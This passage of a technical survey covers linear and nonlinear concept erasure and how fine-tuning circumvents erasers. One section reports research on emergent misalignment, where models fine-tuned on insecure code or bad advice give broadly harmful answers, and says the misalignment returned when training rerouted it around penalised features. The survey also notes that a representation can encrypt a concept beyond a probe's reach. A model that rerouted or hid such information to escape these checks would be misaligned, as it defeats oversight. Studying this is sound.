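The theorem about task labels also applies to SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the difference between the task-label means by design, so by the identity above, some concept information must leak linearly within a task label whenever task and concept are associated. A refitted head can do better with TC-LEACE because TC-LEACE deletes a different direction. In the nurse example, it deletes $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0.6, 1)$, so the head can use a function of $x$ that is unavailable after LEACE or SPLINCE.

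## Fine-tuning around or through an eraser

Fine-tuning trains a network further on a new task and usually changes the hidden layers as well as the head. An eraser's remaining guarantees depend on which layers changed and whether the eraser stays in place.

| Eraser | Layers that train | What linear guardedness covers in the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and kept | Only those above it | The eraser's output, against affine readers |
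| Fixed and kept | Those below it as well | Nothing, once the vectors reaching the eraser covary with the concept in a new direction |
| Active in training, then removed | Usually all | Nothing |

### Training only the layers above the eraser

If every layer below the eraser stays frozen, a given input always produces the same erased vector. The class means at the eraser's output therefore stay equal on the fitting data throughout training. Affine layers cannot recover the concept from these vectors, but training can adjust nonlinear layers to decode it if it helps with the task.

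Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, tested whether gradient descent finds the nonlinear information that LEACE leaves behind. They used LEACE to give all classes in an image dataset the same average image, then trained networks from scratch to predict the class, so training directly rewarded using whatever class information remained. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, LEACE removes at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, and the images stay easy to recognize.

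The networks still learned, but less efficiently. Quirke and Belrose measured the area under the curve of validation loss against training-set size, so a larger area means a network needs more examples. LEACE increased this area for every architecture and dataset they tried, and also raised the final loss. Widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons per layer didn't help, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to explain the difficulty.

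The order in which networks learn may explain this. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first use the means and covariances of their inputs and only later use higher-order statistics. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, showed the same order, so the finding is relevant to fine-tuning.

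Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* by editing images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited CIFAR-10 images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with 10% from guessing. The networks became much less sensitive to these edits later in training. The researchers also found that language models match the frequencies of single tokens before those of token pairs.

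A calculation with one hidden unit illustrates why matched means can delay learning. Let the unit compute $g(w^{\top}x)$ for a smooth function $g$, with a fixed output weight of 1, and let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the concept. While the weights are small, gradient descent approximately increases the average of $y\,g(w^{\top}x)$. Suppose that all the weights equal $w$ and that the first three derivatives of $g$ at zero are 1. Keeping only the leading term of the Taylor expansion gives these growth rates:

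| Data | Lowest-order difference between groups | Growth rate of $w$ | Time from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign, $y = x_1$ | Means | $1$ | 0.99 |
| Four-point dataset, $y = x_1x_2$ | Covariances | $w$ | 4.6 |
| Three-sign parity, $y = x_1x_2x_3$ | Third moments | $w^2$ | 99 |

With equal means, the signal that drives learning is initially proportional to the weight, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. Linear erasure therefore delays learning but does not prevent it. The approximation is crude near $w = 1$, and it does not apply to ReLU units, which bend at zero however small their weights are. Since LEACE also made learning harder for ReLU networks, this mechanism is at most part of the explanation.

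*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same learning order in networks that remove noise from images. The cause of this order is less certain. *Position* (2026) suggests that networks may favour patterns that occur often, and that low-order statistics happen to describe these patterns well in natural data. If so, a network might quickly learn a common nonlinear trace of a concept. And a pretrained network may already compute the features that reveal the concept, so fine-tuning would only have to reweight them.

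In another experiment, Quirke and Belrose trained networks on images edited with their quadratic eraser, QLEACE, which equalizes the classes' covariances as well as their means. QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, and this leaves a trace of the class label that networks can learn to use. Two modern image architectures had a high loss on the edited images for about 16 epochs (passes through the training set). The loss then fell sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. Simple feedforward networks did not learn to use the trace in this way. LEACE cannot add such a trace because it applies the same map to every image, but the delayed drop is a reason not to judge an eraser by a short training run.

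### Training the layers below the eraser

An eraser with matrix $M$ works only while $M\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Training the encoder (the layers below the eraser) changes $X$ and therefore $\Sigma_{XZ}$, but a fixed $M$ still deletes the old directions.

For a small example, let $z$ and $n$ be independent fair signs, with $z = +1$ when $Z = 1$ and $z = -1$ when $Z = 0$. The encoder computes

$$x = (z,\ n + wz),$$

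where the weight $w$ starts at zero. LEACE, fitted at that point, deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second, which is independent of the concept. If training changes $w$, then

$$\Sigma_{XZ} = \tfrac12(1,\ w), \qquad M\Sigma_{XZ} = \tfrac12(0,\ w).$$

The concept has moved out of the eraser's null space. At $w = 1$, the second coordinate of the erased vector averages $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, and a linear rule predicts $Z$ with 75% accuracy.

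Ordinary training makes this change whenever the concept helps with the task. Suppose the task label $y$ equals the common sign of $n$ and $z$ when they agree and is a coin flip when they don't. A head that multiplies the second coordinate by $\theta$ has the expected squared error

$$1 - \theta(1 + w) + \theta^2(1 + w^2).$$

With $w = 0$, the best head has $\theta = \tfrac12$ and an error of $\tfrac34$. The slope with respect to $w$ is $-\tfrac12$ there, so gradient descent increases $w$. The minimum is at $w = 1$ and $\theta = \tfrac12$, where the error is $\tfrac12$. A linear head on the unerased vectors could not do better. The final predictions are the same as they would be without the eraser, even though it was applied at every step.

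Refitting the eraser after every update would block this route on the fitting data. A nonlinear encoder could still learn to output $(n, nz)$, which is the four-point dataset, so LEACE would change nothing and one hidden layer could recover $z$. In its discussion of future work, *LEACE* proposes adding concept scrubbing to pretraining or fine-tuning, but leaves open whether optimizers would "circumvent" the constraint by encoding protected attributes nonlinearly. The example proves that a suitable encoding exists, but not that training would find it. The experiments on erased images don't settle this either, because the data were fixed and only the layers that read them could adapt.

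### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Someone who publishes a debiased language model usually can't control how others fine-tune it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether debiasing survives fine-tuning. They edited RoBERTa, then fine-tuned it to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies, with identifying pronouns removed.

Their main intervention, SentDebias, uses principal component analysis to find a "bias subspace" and then changes each embedding $h$ to

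$$h - \gamma\sum_j \langle h, v_j\rangle v_j,$$

where the $v_j$ are orthonormal directions that span the subspace. At the standard setting of $\gamma = 1$, this is a linear projection. It doesn't necessarily give linear guardedness, because SentDebias does not choose the subspace to contain the covariance with gender labels.

The edit reduced the model's tendency to associate pronouns with occupations before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned classifier was about as biased as it was without the edit. It still recognized surgeons with he/him pronouns 1.3 times as often as surgeons with she/her pronouns. Even at $\gamma = 50$, the biases across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unedited model. This correlation is weak evidence about erasure, because $\gamma = 50$ multiplies the component in the bias subspace by $-49$, which the next layer could undo exactly by rescaling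 its weights.

In a more informative control, Steed and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights, so it could not have inherited any bias from pretraining. Its biases across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. The fine-tuning data alone can evidently teach a classifier most of this pattern. Removing gender from the starting representation does not stop the network from learning it again unless something constrains the representation throughout training.

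Other kinds of debiasing may last longer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first fine-tunes a model with a penalty on bias, then attaches a new head and fine-tunes again without the penalty. According to Steed and colleagues, the first round of fine-tuning can reduce bias in later tasks. This method is not linear erasure, and it provides no guarantee about class means.

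Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, also used no linear eraser and instead debiased the fine-tuning data. They did this in one of three ways: dropping biographies (subsampling) or repeating them (oversampling) until each profession had equal numbers of women and men, or deleting names and gendered words (scrubbing). After fine-tuning RoBERTa, they froze it and retrained only the linear head on the original biographies. The table gives the correlation between each profession's TPR gap and its share of women. The second column measures how easily a probe could extract gender from the fine-tuned representation; higher values mean easier extraction.

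| Training data | Extractability of gender | Correlation before retraining the head | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appeared to remove much of the bias, but retraining the head restored most of it. In another run, Orgad and colleagues kept RoBERTa frozen and trained only the head on subsampled data. The correlation was 0.15, although the representation had not changed. They conclude that low bias combined with high extractability indicates superficial debiasing. Scrubbing looks stable in the table partly because it initially reduced this correlation so little.

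The two 2022 studies disagree about the effect of balancing the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues found that rebalancing had little effect on a pretrained model, and they report a correlation of 0.94 between its biases with and without rebalancing. The correlation would be just as high if rebalancing had halved every bias, but they also describe the biases as relatively stable. They used biographies without pronouns, which may explain some of the disagreement, because the classifier had less explicit gender information for rebalancing to act on.

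### Removing directions only during fine-tuning

More recent work uses projections to influence what a network learns, then removes the projections. Let $P$ be an orthogonal projection that deletes a unit direction $v$, and let a neuron in the next layer have weights $u$. During training, its pre-activation is $u^{\top}Px + b$, and the gradient with respect to $u$ is a multiple of $Px$, which has no component along $v$. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves $u^{\top}v$ unchanged. Adam, a more common optimizer, rescales each coordinate separately, so it can change this value somewhat.

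Removing the projection restores the term $(u^{\top}v)(v^{\top}x)$ to the pre-activation, so the unit responds to $v$ with the weight it had before fine-tuning. A temporary projection can therefore keep fine-tuning from making the next layer more dependent on a direction. But the direction remains in the finished network's activations, where a linear probe can detect it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) applies this idea to language models by projecting chosen directions out of the activations during fine-tuning to change how the model generalizes. One target of such methods is emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

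Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same kind of projection on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf had the unmodified model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The leading directions of the differences in activations between the two prompts formed a "persona subspace". Nadaf projected it out at three of the model's 48 layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers to questions outside the training domain.

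Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Like the random controls for concept scrubbing, this control matched the rank but not the amount of activation removed. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, with adherence falling from 0.902 to 0.000. The judge's alignment score determined both measures, so the second result isn't independent of the first. The projection may still have prevented the model from learning the training task at all, rather than from generalizing too broadly.

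The timing of the projection mattered. Applying it only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, removed 36% of the misalignment. Another variant stopped the weight updates from writing into the subspace, without projecting the activations, and had no effect (26.6%, compared with 26.7%). This is perhaps because the existing weights already write there and later layers could still learn to use it. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of run trained different sets of weights.

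None of this establishes linear guardedness. Nadaf's subspace contains the leading differences between two prompts, which need not include the whole difference in means, and layers without a projection can represent the rest. The zero describes behaviour on 83 groups of questions, so it doesn't bound what a linear classifier could read from the finished model or what the model would do with other prompts.

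*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports another behavioural result, from fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a medical version of BERT, with some features blocked. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The choice of features therefore matters, but better predictions do not establish that the model can no longer represent the artifacts.

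The clearest sign that training can get around such constraints comes from a penalty rather than a projection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a small set of sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. During fine-tuning, they penalized any movement of these features in the harmful direction, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. For features that increase with misalignment, the penalty is the average over training examples of

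$$\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{tuned}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$. Features that decrease with misalignment have the difference reversed.

At one strong setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six domains of bad advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by only 4.14%, whereas it collapsed in Nadaf's experiment. But misalignment returned after prolonged fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers for the same function.

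This rerouting resembles the encoder example, in which training moved the concept to a coordinate the eraser didn't delete. It doesn't require a nonlinear encoding, since a linear feature outside the penalized set would be enough. The result therefore leaves open the question in *LEACE*, where the constraint would remove all linear information about the concept at each layer.

Fine-tuning can also compensate for a constraint. Nadaf reports an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that steered a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning instead of projecting the direction out. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the optimizer compensated for the shift. Steering by a constant amount moves both class means equally, so it leaves the gap between them intact and removes no linear information.

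It is also unclear how widely a single set of directions applies. Nadaf found that three models fine-tuned from the same base had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between fine-tuned models, and argue that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. In their experiments, questions tended to elicit more harmful answers when their representations in the base model were closer to the average of the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. If they are right, the directions to remove depend on the fine-tuning data, and a subspace that works for one fine-tuning run may miss the relevant changes in another.

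## Guarantees that hold against nonlinear layers

Linear guardedness means that the concept groups have the same average representation, but a nonlinear layer can respond to any difference between their distributions. A guarantee for every later layer must therefore limit how much these distributions differ.

### The total variation bound

Let $\tau$ be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any set $S$ of representations:

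$$\tau = \sup_S \big|\Pr(X \in S \mid Z = 1) - \Pr(X \in S \mid Z = 0)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between two groups' distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of representations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For balanced groups, accuracy-based guardedness limits this difference only for half-spaces.

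Suppose that the later layers compute an output $h(X)$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that someone is a nurse. Its average in a group is

$$\mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid Z = z] = \int_0^1 \Pr\big(h(X) > t \mid Z = z\big)\,dt.$$

For each $t$, the representations with $h(x) > t$ form a set, so the probability of that set differs between the groups by at most $\tau$. The averages therefore also differ by at most $\tau$.

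The bound on recovering $Z$ is just as short. A classifier that guesses $Z = 1$ on the set $S$ has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies in the two groups) of

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(\Pr(X \in S \mid Z = 1) - \Pr(X \in S \mid Z = 0)\big) \le \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

If $\tau = 0.1$, the shares of women and men whom any later network labels as nurses differ by at most 10 percentage points, and no classifier predicts gender with a balanced accuracy above 55%. The representations that receive labels more common among women form a single set, so the independence gap, summed over all labels, is at most $2\tau$ however many labels there are. For 28 professions the limit is therefore still 0.2, whereas the bound from linear accuracy in the softmax section is useless for that many labels.

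These bounds cover layers of any depth, including layers trained later, as long as the distribution of $X$ stays fixed and those layers receive no other input that depends on $Z$. However, $\tau$ is unknown. A guarantee needs an upper bound on $\tau$, and a classifier with balanced accuracy $a$ gives only a lower bound, $\tau \ge 2a - 1$. Computing $\tau$ on the sample doesn't give a useful upper bound either, because when the sampled vectors are all distinct, the groups don't overlap and the sample's $\tau$ is 1. Any useful upper bound requires an assumption about how smooth the distributions are.

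### Weaker guarantees and the functions they cover

| Equal in both groups | Later functions covered | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Affine functions | $x_1x_2$ on the four-point dataset |
| Means and covariances | Quadratic functions | The product of three signs |
| Means of edited kernel features | Linear functions of those features | Products of those features |
| Kernel means of the eraser's output, for a characteristic kernel | All functions | None |

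If the groups have the same means and covariances, every quadratic function has the same average in each group, so the Jensen argument for affine predictors also applies to quadratic ones. This guarantee covers one hidden layer of quadratic units but not two, as the three-sign parity example showed.

An eraser that applies the same matrix $M$ to every vector changes the difference in covariances, $\Delta = \Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$, to $M\Delta M^{\top}$, which must be zero for the covariances to match. On the four-point dataset, $\Delta$ has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and deleting both eigenvectors leaves nothing. Keeping only $x_1$ also makes $M\Delta M^{\top}$ zero but preserves one bit of information, so deleting the directions in which the covariances differ most can remove more information than necessary.

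Other methods match covariances with a separate map for each group, as QLEACE does. When these maps are invertible, they may hide information without destroying it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) tested one such method, MiMiC, on toxicity in Qwen2.5-7B. Newly trained probes predicted toxicity with 86.8% accuracy from the original activations and 71.3% after MiMiC. Applying the map's exact inverse raised accuracy to 84.9%.

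Kernel methods run a linear eraser on a richer set of features $\phi(x)$, defined through a kernel function $k(x, x')$, which equals the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$. The usual theorem then applies to predictors that are linear in the edited features, but not to nonlinear ones. For the four-point dataset, suppose the features are $(x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$. Only the third covaries with $Z$, so LEACE sets it to zero and leaves $(x_1, x_2, 0)$. No linear function of the edited features predicts $Z$, but a later layer can multiply the first two to recover the deleted feature.

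*Kernelized Concept Erasure* ran the RLACE game in kernel feature spaces and found the corresponding failure on real data. The erasure could stop particular nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept, but the protection did not transfer to others, such as those with a different kernel. The paper concludes that exhaustively erasing nonlinearly encoded concepts remains an open problem.

A kernel can guarantee full independence only when it is applied to the eraser's output. A kernel is characteristic if the average of $\phi(X)$ determines the distribution of $X$, as it does for the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. With such a kernel, if the erased vectors have the same average $\phi$ in both groups, the two distributions are identical and $\tau = 0$. The distance between the two averages is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

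The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the same thing as a covariance. It adds up the squared covariances between the features of $X$ and the features of $Z$. For a two-valued concept with frequency $p$ and one indicator per value, it works out as

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = 2p^2(1 - p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

On a sample of $n$ examples, the usual estimate is $\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)/n^2$. The matrices $K$ and $L$ contain the kernel values for all pairs of representations and all pairs of labels, respectively, and multiplying by $H$ subtracts averages.

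An MMD of exactly zero gives a guarantee for every later layer, but a small MMD guarantees much less. For the four-point dataset, $\mathrm{MMD} = 1 - e^{-2/\sigma^2}$, which is 0.86 with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.02 with $\sigma = 10$, although $\tau$ is 1 in both cases. A small MMD restricts only smooth functions. The averages of a function with norm at most $B$ in the kernel's function space differ between the two groups by at most $B$ times the MMD. With $\sigma = 10$, a function that is $+1$ on one group and $-1$ on the other needs a norm of at least 101. Shrinking all the vectors has the same effect as widening the kernel, so erasers that minimize HSIC usually normalize their outputs first.

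### Erasers that minimize statistical dependence

Three recent methods train an eraser to reduce MMD or HSIC. They differ mainly in how they preserve other information.

Saillenfest and Lemberger find their orthogonal projection with a method called LEOPARD. It learns a matrix $U$ with $r$ columns by minimizing the MMD between the two groups' projected vectors, plus a penalty that keeps the columns orthonormal. A final step rounds $UU^{\top}$ to an exact projection. A version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE works better, because MMD training alone is poor at removing strong linear signals. The one proven property of this version is that its output remains linearly guarded on the fitting sample, since the second projection is linear. No theorem guarantees that the MMD reaches zero, and there may be no projection of a given rank that makes it zero.

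Obliviator, the method of *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. In each round, it trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original vectors, the previous round's vectors and, if available, the task labels. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information to keep and not at all with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

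It is proven that zero HSIC with a characteristic kernel means independence, but the paper acknowledges that its optimization is non-convex and that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem. Avitan and colleagues also point out a practical obstacle to using the method inside a frozen network. The number of functions kept varies, so the output may not have the dimension that the next layer requires.

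Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder that encodes $X$ as a code $T$ of 512 numbers and reconstructs $X$ from $T$ and the concept label $Z$. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between $T$ and $Z$. Because the decoder receives $Z$ separately, it can reconstruct $X$ well even if $T$ omits the concept.

Their main theorem concerns discrete variables and assumes that $T$ is exactly independent of $Z$. Since $X$ determines $T$, the information that $T$ carries about $X$ is

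$$I(X; T) = I(X, Z; T) = I(Z; T) + I(X; T \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid T, Z),$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy and the last step uses $I(Z; T) = 0$. If the decoder is perfect, $H(X \mid T, Z)$ is zero and $T$ retains $H(X \mid Z)$ bits. No other independent code computed from $X$ can retain more. On the four-point dataset the limit is one bit out of two, and the code $T = x_1$ reaches it, because $x_1$ and $Z$ together determine $x_2$.

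The theorem assumes that $T$ and $Z$ are independent, and this independence is what protects against later layers. It proves that perfect reconstruction preserves as much other information as independence allows. The paper nevertheless describes this result as sufficient conditions for perfect nonlinear guardedness. It also notes that training on finite samples may not reach the ideal conditions.

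These results are for BERT's vectors of the biographies, and all the probes are nonlinear. The figures for Obliviator come from Simai and colleagues, who report the values marked "about" as approximate.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited vectors | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
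| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Autoencoder, stronger HSIC penalty | 54.7% | 72.3% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.6% of the time. The autoencoder has by far the best trade-off in the table, and it uses no profession labels. The researchers trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. This selection favours every method they evaluated this way, but the autoencoder's lead over Obliviator is too large for it to explain easily.

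Two older nonlinear methods, the neural erasers FaRM and KRaM, did better than LEOPARD at removing race (inferred from dialect) from tweet vectors while preserving sentiment. LEOPARD reduced accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 57.2% and at predicting sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM reduced race accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's weaker result to the limits of a linear projection, which has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

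### Putting an independent code back into a frozen network

The autoencoder's decoder can in principle produce vectors that a frozen network can take as input. Decoding every code $T$ with the same value of the concept $Z$ gives a vector of the original size that depends only on $T$. If $T$ is independent of $Z$, so are the decoded vector and everything computed from it.

Simai and colleagues replaced the final activations, just before the output layer, with decoded ones while Qwen2.5-7B generated text. With the 512-number code, perplexity, which measures how poorly the unedited model predicts the generated text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did comparable damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more token positions, gave usable text with a perplexity of 10.9 and lowered the toxicity score from 0.163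 to 0.050.

For their main results they used a different edit, which adds only the change that the decoder makes when the concept value changes from $c$ to $c'$:

$$h' = h + \beta\big[d(e(h), c') - d(e(h), c)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the encoder, $d$ the decoder and $\beta$ the strength of the edit. With $\beta = 1$, toxicity fell to 0.074 at a perplexity of 3.81. But $h'$ still contains the original activation $h$, so the guarantee from the code's independence no longer covers the layers that read $h'$. In this experiment, the edit that would inherit the theorem's guarantee damaged the text far more than this one did.

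### Erasure against a probe

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, doesn't measure dependence at all. It repeatedly trains a neural-network probe and moves the vectors so that the probe loses its signal. Each round has four steps:

1. Take the current probe, retraining it from scratch every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, compute the gradient of the probe's prediction, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest.
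3. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies in those directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
4. Remove the vector's component along the resulting direction, but move it no further than a fixed fraction of its average distance to those neighbours.

The third step is based on the hypothesis that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space and that edits within this region damage other concepts less. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts from vectors after LEACE has been applied and two covariance directions have been removed.

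The evaluation used the same three concepts and 13 language models as the probe results in the section on hidden layers, and measured damage by the drop in accuracy on a second concept, such as profession. When this drop was limited to 1 percentage point, a new probe trained after MANCE++ scored on average 1.6 points above the majority rate. This average covers only the 33 of 39 settings in which at least one round of MANCE++ stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, the average was 0.0 points across 37 settings, compared with 4.0 for Obliviator. Gender was the hardest concept to remove. MANCE++ reduced the gender probe's accuracy to the majority rate in 3 of 13 models at the 1-point limit and in 12 of 13 at the 5-point limit.

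Without the restriction to local directions, 5.7 points of leakage remained at the 1-point limit, and only 20 settings stayed within that limit. This is good evidence for the hypothesis about damage, but the erasure figures are less secure. For each setting, Avitan and colleagues report the round whose test accuracy came closest to the majority rate. Accuracy on 2,400 test examples has a sampling error of about 1 point, so choosing the best of many rounds on those same examples will push the reported leakage towards zero. The test probe also belongs to the same broad family as the probes that guided the edits. The researchers call their results measurements under a fixed probe protocol, not guarantees.

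### Leakage that the main probes missed

Any later output gives a lower bound on $\tau$, so published fairness figures can be used to check the probes. For LEOPARD at rank 50, a neural network trained to predict professions had an independence gap of 0.29 between women and men. The gap is at most $2\tau$, so $\tau$ is at least 0.145, and some classifier predicts gender from the projected vectors with a balanced accuracy of at least 57%. The gender probe reached only 54.1%, so it probably missed some of the leakage, although that figure is ordinary accuracy, which differs slightly from balanced accuracy when the groups are not quite equal in size.

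The discrepancy is larger for Obliviator. Its parity measure on the biographies after erasure, 0.0147, is an average over 28 professions, so the total gap is about 0.41. This implies a $\tau$ of at least 0.2 and a balanced accuracy of at least 60%, but the paper reports that probes fell to about the majority rate. Both results can be right only if the parity figure comes from a less complete stage of erasure, and the paper does not specify which stage it used.

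Simai and colleagues ran further tests on their own codes. On tweets with equal numbers from each race group, a four-layer neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. So $\tau$ is at least about 0.15 for that eraser, and a later layer that reproduced the nearest-neighbour rule would have a parity gap of about 15 points.

They also tested for independence directly, by comparing the HSIC on new data with its values after randomly shuffling the concept labels. They ran the test on 20 separate subsamples at the 5% significance level, so for a code that was independent of the concept, the tests would wrongly reject independence about once.

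| Rejections of independence, out of 20 | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tweets with mention as the task | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Race, tweets with sentiment as the task | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The test rejected independence every time for the unedited vectors. HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67, and according to the paper, detecting the remaining dependence takes thousands of examples. But the rejections show that these codes do not meet the theorem's independence condition. They passed earlier tests with 1,000 examples because the sample was small.

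### The cost when task and concept are associated

Independence limits task accuracy if the concept groups differ in their task labels. Let $\beta$ be the total variation distance between the groups' true label distributions, which for two labels is the difference in the share of nurses used earlier. Within each group, a classifier's error rate is at least the distance between its predicted labels and the true ones. The predicted labels of the two groups can differ by at most $\tau$, so by the triangle inequality the two error rates add up to at least $\beta - \tau$. If the smaller group makes up a share $w$ of the data, then

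$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - w(\beta - \tau)$$

whenever $\tau$ is below $\beta$. In the example in which 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, $\beta$ is 0.6 and $w$ is 0.5. Full independence therefore caps accuracy at 70%, however good the eraser and the head are. With $\tau = 0.1$, the cap is 75%.

The same example shows that preserving the most information doesn't necessarily preserve what a task needs. Suppose the representation consists of profession and gender, and the code records only whether someone has the profession typical of their gender. 80% of women and 80% of men do, so the code is independent of gender. The code and gender together determine profession, so reconstruction is perfect. The code meets every condition of the autoencoder theorem, but it contains no information about profession, because 80% of nurses and 80% of surgeons have the profession typical of their gender.

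Simai and colleagues assume that the information to be preserved is independent of the concept, an assumption that profession violates in this example. They tested such violations on synthetic data by varying how strongly the concept depended on one of three hidden quantities. Leakage stayed at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the code gradually lost that quantity but kept the other two almost perfectly.

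Perfect reconstruction under independence also restricts the data. Within each group, the encoder must give different vectors different codes, and the codes must have the same distribution in both groups. The vectors in the two groups must therefore have the same list of probabilities, apart from order. If one group has two equally likely vectors and the other has two vectors with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, no deterministic encoder can satisfy both requirements. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) studies such limits in general, including the conditions the data and the eraser must meet to reach them.

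Erasing a concept can reduce accuracy on a task much more when the two are correlated. *Obliviator* varied the association between race and sentiment in a set of tweets and erased race until a probe predicted it with only 55% accuracy. When both sentiments had equal shares of the two race groups, sentiment accuracy fell by 0.9 points, from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, it fell by 14.6 points, from 72.4% to 57.8%. *Obliviator* attributes the larger loss to biased estimates of HSIC from skewed samples. Part of the loss would remain even with perfect estimates, because making a representation independent of race on skewed data also removes sentiment information.

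For the biographies, the limit is less severe than the losses in the table suggest. The labels predicted by a classifier on unedited vectors had an independence gap of 0.57, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.29. If the true professions are divided about as unevenly by gender, full independence caps accuracy at around 87%, above the 80% reached with the unedited vectors. The association between gender and profession therefore does not by itself force accuracy below 80%. The losses must also depend on how BERT's vectors combine gender and profession, or on weaknesses of the erasers.

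This calculation supports the main reply from researchers who report usable trade-offs. *Obliviator* argues that the loss from erasure reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the world. It reports smaller losses on Llama and DeepSeek vectors than on BERT's. Simai and colleagues likewise kept 76.3% profession accuracy on DeepSeek vectors, with gender accuracy at about 57%. Profession accuracy on the unedited vectors was 84.8%, so the loss was still 8.5 percentage points.

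### The intractability conjecture

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept so that no nonlinear predictor can recover it is intractable in general, unless the eraser destroys the representation. They reason that a representation could encode the concept cryptographically.

Suppose a network's activations contain some random bits and an encrypted copy of the concept label, which only a secret key can decrypt. Without the key, no efficient probe can distinguish the two groups, nor, in practice, can an HSIC estimate. An eraser that learns from probes or HSIC estimates therefore cannot find what to delete. But a later layer whose weights contain the key can decrypt the label exactly, so $\tau$ is 1. Without the key, the only safe option is to delete everything that might be part of the encrypted label.

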